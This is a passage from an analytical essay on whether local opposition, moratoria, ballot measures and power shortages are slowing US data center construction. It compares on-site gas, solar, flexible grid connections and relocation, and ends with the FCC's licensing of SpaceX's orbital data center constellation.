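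Projects classed as delayed can later be abandoned. The Digital Gateway made up more than half of the $46 billion in delays in that first report, and its main developer has since given up on it. A quarterly total can't capture these later outcomes, which determine whether a delay matters.

A better measure would multiply each project's capacity by the time lost. Suppose ten 100-megawatt data centers are due to open on the same day. Over the next five years they should provide 5,000 megawatt-years of capacity. Opponents stop two for good, which removes 1,000 megawatt-years. Three move to other sites and open two years late, which removes 600, and five open six months late, which removes 250. Opposition has blocked or delayed all ten projects, but the loss is 1,850 megawatt-years, or 37%. The loss would be smaller if another company built replacements for the two that were stopped.

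No tracker publishes a figure like that, but two others count only or almost only cancellations. Heatmap Pro, the research arm of the climate news site Heatmap, reviewed press accounts, public records and project announcements. It found at least 20 cancellations after local opposition in the first quarter of 2026, worth more than $41.7 billion and representing at least 3.5 gigawatts of demand. That is about a quarter of the projects and a third of the value that Data Center Watch counted for the same months, so most of Data Center Watch's total seems to be delays.

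Heatmap counted 25 data center cancellations in 2025, up from 6 in 2024 and 2 the year before, Gizmodo reported. The projects canceled in 2025 represented 4.7 gigawatts. Residents or activists opposed 99 of the 770 planned data centers in Heatmap's database, or about 13%. The 2025 cancellations equaled about 3% of the 770.

Carbon Direct also found 6 cancellations in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The match is reassuring, although both organizations rely heavily on public reports and may have used the same ones. By May 15, 2026, Carbon Direct had listed 46 projects that opponents had blocked, stalled or forced developers to withdraw, worth more than $170 billion in total. That total is incomplete because 11 of the projects have no public value. Carbon Direct also reports more than 20 further cancellations in 2026, which brings the yearly figures to more than 50. This exceeds the 46 projects on its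 list, so some of its categories must overlap or differ.

The consultancy, now called Relae, counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted that quarter at $64 billion. Relae's count averages just over five cancellations a month, compared with four or five in early 2026. Cancellations have stayed high, but the steep rise of the previous winter has not continued.

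The canceled projects are a small part of what developers have announced. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that the US had 241 gigawatts of disclosed data center projects at the end of 2025, up from 93 a year earlier, according to the American Public Power Association. The cancellations Heatmap counted from January 2025 to March 2026 total 8.2 gigawatts, or 3.4% of the 241. That percentage understates the effect of the cancellations, because only a third of the disclosed capacity was in active development and many of the other projects may never go ahead. The canceled capacity equals roughly 10% of the active third, which is about 80 gigawatts.

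Opposition is only one explanation for late projects. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, found that developers planned to finish 140 projects with 16 gigawatts of demand in 2026, and estimated that 30 to 50% would be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline blamed a combination of power constraints, equipment shortages and community opposition. Sightline's database had only nine canceled projects in February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Data Center Watch itself warned in its first report that blaming opposition alone oversimplifies the causes.

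Data center construction has continued, with nearly six gigawatts coming online in 2025 by Sightline's count. The 2026 total would be higher if half of the 16 gigawatts planned for the year opened on time, but only five gigawatts were under construction in February. SemiAnalysis objected to sweeping claims about delays, noting that it had correctly predicted 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2026 because many of its sites were on schedule. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledged the cancellations and moratoria but found that they were "not the whole story".

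For Feilden's claim, this means that getting a particular project approved has become harder in much of the US since 2024, while the industry as a whole has kept building. A company with enough money can buy options on several sites and build on those that win approval, which makes building on the ground more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

### What the polls found

Gallup found that about seven in ten Americans oppose having a data center in their area. TechRadar reported a lower figure in the headline *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. Differences in wording, sample or date could explain the gap, so the two figures can't show whether opposition is rising.

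An earlier survey, which Data Center Watch cited in its first report, found that most Americans supported building data centers in general but were skeptical of projects in their own communities. National support is little use to a developer at a county hearing, because the people who attend are mostly those who would live near the site, and the officials who vote on the project need their support at the next election.

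### Local and state moratoria

Towns and counties adopted the first moratoria, often after a fight over one project. Monroe County and Jones County in Georgia both passed theirs after refusing data centers in 2025. More recently, governments have begun to act before any developer applies. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) includes the example of Cleveland, whose council temporarily paused new standalone data centers while it worked on rules. This removes some of the advantage a developer gains by arriving early and quietly.

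Data Center Watch counted more than 300 state bills about data centers filed in the first six weeks of 2026. Lawmakers from both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing the first. An executive order created the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026) to study the benefits and risks of large data centers and possible policies for them.

New York acted first, on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to one year on state environmental permits for new data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Projects that already have their permits may be able to continue. As of July, lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay data centers. Six of the bills had failed and a governor had vetoed a seventh, according to S&P Global, which cited the National Conference of State Legislatures.

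Governor Greg Abbott's August order to verify data center projects halted approvals of new grid connections in Texas, so Carbon Direct counts it as the second statewide moratorium. But the order is meant to sort real projects from weak ones, not to keep data centers out.

A moratorium in Virginia would matter more than any of these, because the state has more than 680 data centers operating or planned. In October 2026, Senators Russet Perry, a Democrat from Loudoun County, and Danica Roem of Prince William County filed Senate Bill 843. It would stop local governments and two state agencies from approving data centers between July 2027 and July 2030, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026). Its stated purpose is to give Virginia time to plan for the effects on the grid, transmission lines and customers' bills, according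 to Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026).

The bill covers almost every way to get a project approved, including rezonings, special-use permits, site plans and plans of development (Scott, 2026, *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia*). Because it covers site plans, it would also stop projects that qualify by right. It would block on-site power plants and distribution lines that serve only data centers, so a developer couldn't avoid the pause by generating its own electricity.

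Part of the three-year pause would overlap with the wait for power. A developer that asked Dominion for a large connection in Loudoun County in 2027 might wait until 2031 or later, if the four to seven years that Dominion disclosed in 2024 still apply. But the ban on new lines could prevent the utility from using that time to prepare. The bill could also cause a rush of applications, because developers would have a strong reason to get approvals before July 2027.

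Lawmakers will debate the bill and several similar ones in January 2027. Governor Abigail Spanberger has proposed action against secrecy around data centers but has not backed a moratorium, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy* (2026). If she vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override her. The bill is evidence of how far opposition has advanced in the world's best-known data center market, but it isn't yet an obstacle to building there.

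### The ballot in November 2026

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026) classified the measures in *Voters favored limiting data center development* for the election reference site Ballotpedia.

| Result | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
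| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved another binding limit | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected a rezoning or other step toward building | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected a review requirement | 1 | North Dakota |

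The limits differ in strength. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters must approve any data center costing more than $450 million on one particular site. Nine of the 40 results have no legal force.

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's conclusion that the data center boom "hit a roadblock on election night". Bloomberg reported that only one town in dozens had voted in favor of data centers. Even that slightly overstates the town's support, because voters there, in Harwood, North Dakota, only declined to add a review requirement. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) connects the results to electricity bills, land use and local control.

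The 40-to-1 result is strong evidence that voters usually favor limits when data centers go to a local vote. They also favored limits in all six local measures decided earlier in 2026. Three more votes are due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota. But the places that voted are not a random sample, because measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. Thousands of American towns and counties held no such vote, and developers can look for sites there.

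The effect on candidates is less clear. Politicians of both parties campaigned on data centers and electricity bills, but AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to the newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). A local race can be enough to stop a project, as happened in Cascade Locks and Warrenton.

### What developers offer

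Developers usually argue first that a data center will bring in tax revenue, and this argument is strong in Loudoun County, which depends heavily on that revenue. It is weaker where the county has agreed to a tax abatement, because residents then get less in return for accepting the building. Perry, Ohio, addressed this problem in November by requiring developers of very large data centers to provide financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives.

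Companies and politicians have promised that data centers will cover the electricity costs they create. In January 2026 Microsoft pledged to pay rates that cover the cost of serving its data centers and not to ask for local property tax reductions. That month governors in PJM's region pledged to use their powers to "allocate costs to data centers and protect residential customers", according to S&P Global. Such promises are hard for residents to check, and a company that pays for its own substation can still raise the capacity price for everyone.

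Closed-loop cooling addresses the complaint about water more directly. It circulates the same liquid through the building and removes the heat with fans or chillers, so it needs little new water after the first filling. But these generally use more electricity than evaporation would, which worsens the complaint about power. Critics cited by TechSpot also argue that even efficient systems can strain a local water supply when a campus is large enough. The technology let Beale continue in Tucson without city water, but the promise of a separate water supply didn't win over the planning board in Port St. Lucie.

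Carbon Direct found that benefit packages offered late in a dispute "consistently fail" because residents see them as concessions. The finding comes only from projects that opponents had blocked or stalled, which leaves out any that a late offer saved, so it can't show how often such offers work. The advice to talk to residents before making private deals is still sensible, but the evidence that it works is mostly a handful of cases.

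Changing the site or the design seems to work better than offering more money. Tract found a mayor who supported its project, and DC Blox made its building smaller and moved it away from homes. Both companies needed another suitable piece of land, which is easier to find for a 50-megawatt building than for a one-gigawatt campus.

Many developers now prefer to get around the power shortage by building their own power plants, but this can make local opposition worse. They get electricity sooner than they would from the grid, but they have to persuade neighbors to accept a power station as well as a data center. Data Center Watch warned in its first report that projects with their own power plants are likely to attract additional opponents, and TechSpot reported the same problem with natural gas in September 2026.

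## Getting power sooner without leaving the ground

A gas plant may draw more opposition to a data center, but it can also supply power years before the grid does. It is one of several ways to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and orbital data centers have to improve on the best of them. A satellite launched in 2030 would be running before the rest of Kao Data's campus in Harlow gets grid power, but the same customer might be able to open a data center in Texas in 2028. Grid queues may also get shorter. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026) notes that orbital companies are competing with a British system that regulators are redesigning because long waits have become so costly.

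### Gas plants on site

Large data centers that generate power on site usually burn natural gas from a pipeline. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) introduced a tracker from the research firm Cleanview that covers four kinds of equipment. A simple-cycle turbine burns gas to spin a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, which saves fuel but takes longer to build. Reciprocating engines work like very large car engines, and fuel cells turn gas into electricity chemically, without burning it. Some developers use generators on semitrailers, or turbines first designed for aircraft and warships.

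A data center with no grid connection needs spare generators because it has no other backup. A 100-megawatt campus might install thirteen 10-megawatt engines so that ten can run while others are being repaired. A plant's announced capacity therefore overstates the computing it can support, in this example by 30%.

By October 2026 developers had announced more than 100 gigawatts of on-site gas plants, up from about 90 in June. Construction has not started on most of them. Of the 59 data centers in the 90-gigawatt figure, four were operating and six were under construction, Axios reported. By Thomas's count, operating capacity has nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction has roughly quadrupled. Some of that increase may come from closer tracking, since Cleanview now updates its data every day. Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* puts total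 US gas capacity in development at 378 gigawatts, up 50%.

*US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that on-site plants will power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. It estimates that the grid gains barely 15 gigawatts of reliable capacity a year for all customers combined, and that its spare capacity will run out by 2027. It also finds that developers avoided the backlog at the big turbine makers far more easily than many had feared, by buying from companies such as Bloom Energy, Bergen Engines and Wärtsilä. The analysts work for SemiAnalysis, which sells the model behind the forecast, but Cleanview's figures support the same conclusion.

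Smaller machines are also much quicker to get than large turbines, which take about five years. xAI holds the record, having opened a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026). But xAI started with a vacant factory and relied on turbines without air permits, which few developers could do. An analyst at Rystad Energy gave a more typical estimate, telling the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a data center powered by converted aircraft engines could open in two years, and that speed matters more to developers than cost or efficiency (刘, 2026, *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*). The building itself takes about two years, so power would no longer delay the opening.

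The extra cost of getting power sooner by generating it on site depends on the price of gas, the number of spare generators and the price of grid power. A one-gigawatt data center running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. If on-site power costs $50 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, the operator would spend an extra $438 million a year, or about $2.2 billion over five years. Forethought estimates that a grid-connected data center of that size costs $37.6 billion over five years, including chips, so on-site power would add about 6%.

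Developers weigh this against the cost of waiting. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that each quarter of delay costs a one-gigawatt data center about $10 billion in revenue, 刘 reported. His estimate may be high, since Nvidia sells the chips, and it counts revenue rather than profit. But even if the true loss were a tenth of that, a quarter's delay would cost more than twice the annual premium in the example.

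A gas plant also needs a pipeline, which can face the same delays as a power line. Regulators in New Mexico blocked a permit for a gas pipeline to a large off-grid data center that Oracle plans to use. In September 2026 Oracle warned the developer that it would put off its payments if the site didn't open on time in 2028.

### Solar panels and batteries

A developer can avoid both the pipeline and the power line by building a solar farm next to the data center. The panels have to supply the computers during the day and charge batteries for the night.

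A 100-megawatt data center uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. If the sun is high enough for ten hours, solar panels supply 1,000 of those directly and batteries deliver the other 1,400. At 90% efficiency, the batteries need to take in about 1,560, so the panels must produce about 2,560 megawatt-hours a day. Desert panels that track the sun average about 27% of their rated output, so each megawatt of panels produces 6.5 megawatt-hours a day, and the site needs about 400 megawatts of them.

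That design works on an average day but fails in winter. If the panels average only 18% of their rating in December, the site needs about 600 megawatts of panels. Three cloudy days at a third of normal winter output would still leave it about 4,600 megawatt-hours short.

| Design for a constant 100 megawatts | Panels (MW) | Batteries (MWh) | Gas backup (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average day | 400 | 1,400 | none |
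| Clear winter day | 600 | 1,400 | none |
| Three cloudy winter days, batteries only | 600 | 6,000 | none |
| Three cloudy winter days, with gas | 600 | 1,400 | 100 |

Covering the cloudy spell with batteries would more than quadruple the battery capacity, and the extra capacity would sit idle most of the year. Gas generators can cover the spell more cheaply. If ten such spells came in a year, gas would supply about 5% of the electricity.

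Forethought estimates that a one-gigawatt data center with solar panels and gas backup costs $36.8 billion over five years, slightly less than one on the grid. With enough batteries to do without gas, it costs $42.5 billion, 13% more than on the grid. Forethought labels the cheaper case bullish, so a developer would probably pay somewhat more than $36.8 billion.

Forethought then compared off-grid solar on the ground with solar in orbit. It estimates that a panel in orbit produces three to five times as much power as it would at a good site on the ground. With panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites, orbital power would cost the same as off-grid solar if the launch price were about $250 per kilogram. That is about a sixth of the early 2026 price of about $1,500 per kilogram.

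The launch price would have to fall to about $50 for orbital power to match the cheapest power on the ground, not counting the cost of making that ground power continuous. The gap between the two thresholds is large mainly because an off-grid site needs batteries and backup. Orbital power is therefore most competitive where developers can't get any grid connection, and a connection that works for most of the year would remove much of its advantage.

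Lux Research's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Future of AI Infrastructure?* advises developers to stay on the ground partly because the same solar and cooling equipment lasts far longer there. Forethought already accounts for this in its totals by spreading the cost of ground infrastructure over 20 years and writing off orbital hardware after five.

Off-grid solar takes a lot of land. At six acres per megawatt, a common rule of thumb, 600 megawatts of panels would cover 3,600 acres, compared with 2,100 for the whole Digital Gateway project in Virginia. A site that size is possible in west Texas but not near Ashburn or London.

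Size is a harder limit. Horton (2026) accepts in *AI is going to run out of power* that solar panels and batteries are quick to make and could power a 100-megawatt data center. Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, argues that they can't power a gigawatt one, because any large private network needs made-to-order high-voltage transformers, which have recently taken five years or more to arrive. A developer could divide a campus into ten blocks, each with its own panels and batteries, but the blocks couldn't back each other up. The transformer objection also applies to very large gas plants.

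### Connecting sooner by cutting back

Grid planners normally assume that a new data center will draw its full power when the grid is most strained during the year, which is often why a new line or transformer is needed. With a flexible connection, the customer agrees to draw less from the grid at those times and in return can connect before the upgrade is finished. It can do this by pausing work, moving it to another site or running its own generators.

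Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, estimated how much new load American grids could take on these terms. The Duke University researchers collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover 95% of the country's peak demand. For each area they took the highest demand in summer and in winter as the most the system could serve. They then added a constant new load and cut it back in any hour when the total went over that limit:

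share cut = sum over the year of max(0, *D* + *L* − *P*) / (8,760 × *L*)

Here *D* is existing demand in a given hour, *L* is the new load and *P* is the seasonal limit. If a grid can serve 100 gigawatts, existing demand is 94 and the new load is 10, the total is 104, so the new load has to drop by 4 gigawatts, to 6, for that hour. In most hours existing demand is far below 90, so the new load can run in full. On average, demand in the 22 areas was only 53% of its peak.

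Norris and colleagues increased *L* until the share cut reached a chosen limit.

| Share of the new load's energy cut | New load (GW) | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

A 0.25% cut equals a complete shutdown for 22 hours a year. It is spread over 85 hours because most of the reductions are partial, and the data center keeps at least half its power in almost nine out of ten of those hours.

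That is still much more interruption than the industry is used to. The most common standard for data centers allows 1.6 hours of downtime a year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap*, which argues that speed and scale matter more than perfect uptime for AI. A data center with backup generators could keep running through the 85 hours, if its air permit allows it to use them when there is no outage. If a one-gigawatt data center instead lost 0.25% of its work, it would give up about $100 million in revenue a year at Huang's figure, roughly what it would lose by opening one day late.

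The 76 gigawatts is an estimate of potential, and grids may not be able to connect that much load. The estimate leaves out transmission, so a data center could stay within the regional limit and still overload the line to its own substation. It also uses a nine-year average, and the cuts would be longer in a year with a severe winter storm. The potential also varies by region. At the 0.5% limit, PJM could take 18 gigawatts, but it expects data centers to add about 30 between 2024 and 2030.

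Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) also suggests that existing plants have room to run more. It found that if demand from data centers grows faster than expected, existing gas and coal plants will meet 55 to 85% of the extra demand in 2030, because so little new capacity can open by then. Much of the extra power would therefore be dirty.

Some grids offered versions of this before the study. In 2022 ERCOT created an interim process for connecting large loads within two years, and flexible loads might get more megawatts under it. Operators had registered more than 750 megawatts of computing load, much of it cryptocurrency mining, to let ERCOT control its draw. One mining company at times cut its power use by 95%. In California, the utility PG&E started a pilot called Flex Connect that connects some customers sooner if they cut back when the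 network is short of capacity.

Texas made a basic form of flexibility compulsory in 2025. Senate Bill 6 requires new loads of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. This protects other customers but doesn't by itself connect a data center any sooner. The Southwest Power Pool's plan to connect loads within months and FERC's June 2026 orders go further because they would reward customers for flexibility.

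AI companies have less experience cutting their power use than cryptocurrency miners, who can stop at any time without losing their work. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that operators can route some inference to regions with spare power but still need firm supply. Pausing a training run across thousands of chips is harder. As Ostrovsky points out, data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. In March 2026 Tim Profeta, a co-author of the Duke study, said the next step was to demonstrate how flexibility could work in practice, according to the Nicholas Institute (2026), the Duke center that published it.

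### Building somewhere else

Computing work that can be done in orbit can also be done a few hundred miles away over fiber-optic cable, so a customer considering a satellite because northern Virginia is full could first consider most of the US. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the country already has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble delivering it to them. Developers can partly solve that problem by building closer to the power.

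New large data centers are concentrated in states with plentiful or cheap energy, including Texas, West Virginia, Ohio, Utah and Pennsylvania, Liu reported. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* describes companies that choose sites by their power supply and reuse old cryptocurrency mines because these already have large grid connections. Google bought the energy developer Intersect, which builds solar farms and batteries alongside data centers in Texas.

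Texas is the most popular choice for the largest projects. Ontiveros and colleagues report that several leading developers plan campuses there with more than five gigawatts of on-site power, partly because gas plants get permits more easily. They also warn that only a few campuses of that size show signs of credible development.

Texas's advantage may not last. ERCOT forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Politics could end the advantage sooner. *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that Governor Abbott's August order also froze the air permits developers need to get around the grid freeze by burning gas. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to pause all new approvals until the legislature, whose session runs until May 2027, protects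 residents. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants new data centers to pay all their power costs and to build only on old industrial land. These are campaign promises, but developers had moved to both states.

The Gulf states offer cheap energy and capital, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), few large AI projects had gone abroad by May 2025, when almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the US. Carnegie found that American projects still move faster than those in most other countries, though grid limits, permits and opposition are eroding that lead. War has since made the Gulf riskier. In April 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI wrote that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment.

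British developers have less to gain from building in neighboring countries. By Carnegie's estimate, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon campus in Indiana. The gap doesn't prove that European grids are to blame, but it suggests that a company in a hurry would look outside Europe.

### How much the industry has built

Constraints on the ground have not stopped data center capacity from growing. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data centers' electricity use rose 17% worldwide in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3%. The increase for data centers equals 8 gigawatts of constant draw. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers to triple by 2030, although it says bottlenecks are limiting how fast they can expand in the near term.

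AI data centers had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to *AI energy use*, Epoch AI's index of its research. Individual sites are growing even faster than the total, and the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

In the US, developers brought nearly six gigawatts online in 2025, by Sightline Climate's count. Estimates for 2026 vary widely. In June, Ontiveros and colleagues forecast 21 gigawatts. Horton, citing Bloomberg, wrote that developers had planned 12 gigawatts of campuses for the year, only a third of which were under construction. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and the final total isn't known yet.

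Capacity under construction is better evidence than planned capacity. 刘 reported that the website Data Center Map lists more than 3,000 operating data centers in the US, with 49.2 gigawatts of demand. Another 400, with 69.6 gigawatts, are under construction, and developers plan nearly 1,200 more, with 276.3 gigawatts. The average site under construction is about ten times the size of the average operating site. According to 虎嗅网, other counts of the capacity under construction range from 57 to 90 gigawatts.

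American developers are building roughly as much capacity as the country now has, and possibly more. Some of it will open late. A campus can count as under construction long before it has power for every building, and large ones open in stages. Stargate, the data center program led by OpenAI, had 0.3 gigawatts running in Abilene, Texas, in April 2026. Epoch AI projects more than 9 gigawatts for the program in 2029.

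These projects would keep capacity growing for a while even if approvals stopped. 虎嗅网 considered an extreme case in which every American project that hasn't broken ground is frozen and the rest finish on time. Total capacity would still reach 120 to 150 gigawatts by about 2028, or 2 to 2.5 times today's level, and then stop growing. A nationwide freeze in late 2026 would therefore limit capacity mainly after 2028.

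### Will power stop the growth of AI?

Epoch AI has made the best-known case that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Four of its researchers argued this in December 2025, and Ostrovsky set out the reasoning again in July 2026. American AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, not much less than the 120 gigawatts that all of US industry used on average in 2025. US electricity output has barely grown for decades, but demand hadn't grown either and prices stayed roughly flat, so the lack of growth doesn't show that the US can't produce more power when it's needed.

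The main step in the argument is that chips cost far more than the electricity to run them, so a company that can afford the chips can also afford to pay a lot extra for power. It can buy gas turbines, build solar farms or accept a flexible connection. The largest US power plant produces about 7 gigawatts, too little for the 10-gigawatt training runs that may come by 2030, but companies could link several data centers by fiber. Ostrovsky says supply will "probably" keep up with demand.

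Supply appears to be responding. BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026) forecasts record additions of clean power, driven by data centers and tax credits. The surge in on-site gas is also what we would expect if Epoch AI's argument is right.

Critics reply that buyers can't get equipment that factories haven't made, however much they pay. Large turbines and transformers are backlogged, and Horton notes that portable turbines are also taking longer to get as more data centers order them. Transformer makers are as wary of expanding as the turbine companies, since ABB, one of the largest, had to close factories and cut jobs after demand collapsed in the early 2000s. The success of the newer engine and fuel cell makers weakens this objection for the next few years. The objection is stronger for the 2030s, because Horton calculates that AI could need 500 gigawatts in that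 decade if current trends continue.

The investment banks are also gloomier than Epoch AI. Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and the grid to fall 70 gigawatts short, 刘 reported. On-site gas, fuel cells and nuclear power would close just over half of that gap, leaving 33 gigawatts unserved. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) takes its title from a Goldman Sachs banker and cites the bank's count of 86 projects canceled or significantly delayed since January. But Goldman links 76 of them directly to local opposition, so the count is better evidence of that opposition than of a power shortage.

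CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues that electricity limits American AI more than chips do, because the largest companies can't get enough power for the chips they already own. Its example is xAI's rented gas generators in Memphis. Epoch AI uses the same case to show that companies can get power quickly if they pay for it. The two readings are compatible, because power was scarce enough that xAI had to use an expensive alternative, and that alternative worked.

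Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a bottleneck. CSIS and the banks show that many projects will open later than their developers want, while Epoch AI claims only that the industry as a whole will keep growing quickly. Through the end of 2026, the evidence fits Epoch AI's claim, since the constraints have made building slower and more expensive but haven't stopped it. A company tied to one site, on a power line with no spare capacity, can be delayed by five years or more. A company that can choose its site and pay for its own power plant can probably still open in two or three years, with the power adding perhaps 5 to 15% to its costs, based on the rough figures above.

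That estimate is least reliable for gigawatt campuses due after 2028, because they will compete for the same turbines and transformers. It doesn't apply in states that stop approvals altogether.

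## What an orbital data center needs instead: licenses, launches and consent

No governor or county board can refuse a data center in orbit. An American company building one needs a radio license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and a launch from a rocket operator licensed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). People who live under the satellites can comment on the plans but can't vote on them. Whether deploying in space is getting easier, as Feilden says, depends mostly on these two federal agencies and a few rocket companies.

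### What the FCC examines

Satellites exchange commands and data with the ground by radio, and one operator's signals can interfere with another's. The FCC assigns frequencies to commercial users to prevent this. It also sets launch deadlines so that companies can't hold unused frequencies that others want (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). By law, it must decide whether a license would serve the public interest, and it reviews each operator's plan for avoiding collisions and disposing of old satellites.

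The FCC normally considers applications for large constellations in "processing rounds", which group all the companies that want the same frequencies so that the first applicant can't shut out the rest.

A license doesn't show that the data center will work. Engineers still have to remove heat from the chips and protect them from radiation, which can corrupt data or damage the chips, but the FCC's approval doesn't depend on their doing either.

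### SpaceX's application for a million satellites

SpaceX applied on January 30, 2026, for permission to operate up to one million satellites. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the agency accepted the application for filing five days later and gave the public until March 6 to object. The FCC received well over a thousand comments and approved the constellation, which SpaceX calls Starmind, on November 25. The process took just under ten months, and a rezoning for one campus in Virginia can take longer.

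SpaceX asked for very little radio spectrum because its Starmind satellites will send data by laser to each other and to the company's Starlink internet satellites, which will relay it to the ground. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that Starmind may use radio only for backup and emergency commands. It gets no protection from other operators' interference and must stop any transmission that causes them harmful interference. A competitor without its own internet constellation would need more spectrum or a deal with a company that has one.

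The FCC also limited the satellites to altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers, although SpaceX had asked for up to 2,000. According to Smith, it set four deadlines. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) gives the same dates for the first satellite, the halfway point and the full constellation. SpaceX's *Waiver Requests* (2026) describes the rules in force when it filed.

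| Share of the constellation in orbit | Rule when SpaceX applied | SpaceX's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite | none | November 2033 |
| 10% | none | November 2035 |
| 50% | 6 years after the license | November 2038 (12 years) |
| 100% | 9 years after the license | November 2040 (14 years) |

SpaceX had asked to have no deadlines. Those it received follow the pattern of seven, nine, 12 and 14 years that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio, uses for large constellations. The license lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If that happens in 2028, the license will expire in 2043, only three years after the last deadline.

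### A cheap place in line

Companies with large constellations have usually had to post a bond that rises from $1 million to $5 million, which they lose if they miss their deadlines. SpaceX asked to be excused, and the FCC required no bond. Spread over a million satellites, the full $5 million would have come to $5 each. Texas asks data center developers for $50,000 per megawatt before it will study their grid connections. At that rate, a million satellites carrying 150 kilowatts of computing each would require $7.5 billion.

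Holding an orbital license costs far less than holding a place in a grid queue, and SpaceX can keep its license until 2035 by launching a single satellite. The million satellites in its application are no more reliable a forecast of what will be built than the 445.8 gigawatts in the Texas queue.

Amazon, which is building its own internet constellation, called SpaceX's application "speculative warehousing". In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX replied that it isn't asking for exclusive use of any frequency or orbit, so it has nothing to hoard. That answer is fair for radio frequencies but weaker for orbits, because two companies can share an altitude but each satellite leaves less room for the next.

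Amazon's record shows that a license doesn't guarantee launches on schedule. Amazon has permission for 3,236 internet satellites and had to launch half of them by mid-2026. In March, SpaceX wrote that Amazon had launched only 180 and quoted FCC Chairman Brendan Carr's estimate that Amazon would miss the target by about 1,000. SpaceX is a rival and chose the comparison to embarrass Amazon, but Amazon had itself asked the FCC for more time.

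### The other applicants

By July 2026, four American companies had asked to operate orbital data centers, according to *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (DarkSky International and two other environmental groups, 2026). SpaceX was the only one with approval when the FCC announced its decision in November.

| Company | Satellites | Altitude requested | Filed in 2026 | Status on November 25 |
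|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | up to 1,000,000 | 500–2,000 km | January 30 | approved |
| Starcloud | up to 88,000 | 600–850 km | February 4 | pending |
| Blue Origin | up to 51,600 | 500–1,800 km | March 19 | pending |
| Cowboy Space | up to 20,000 | 700–1,000 km | May 11 | pending |

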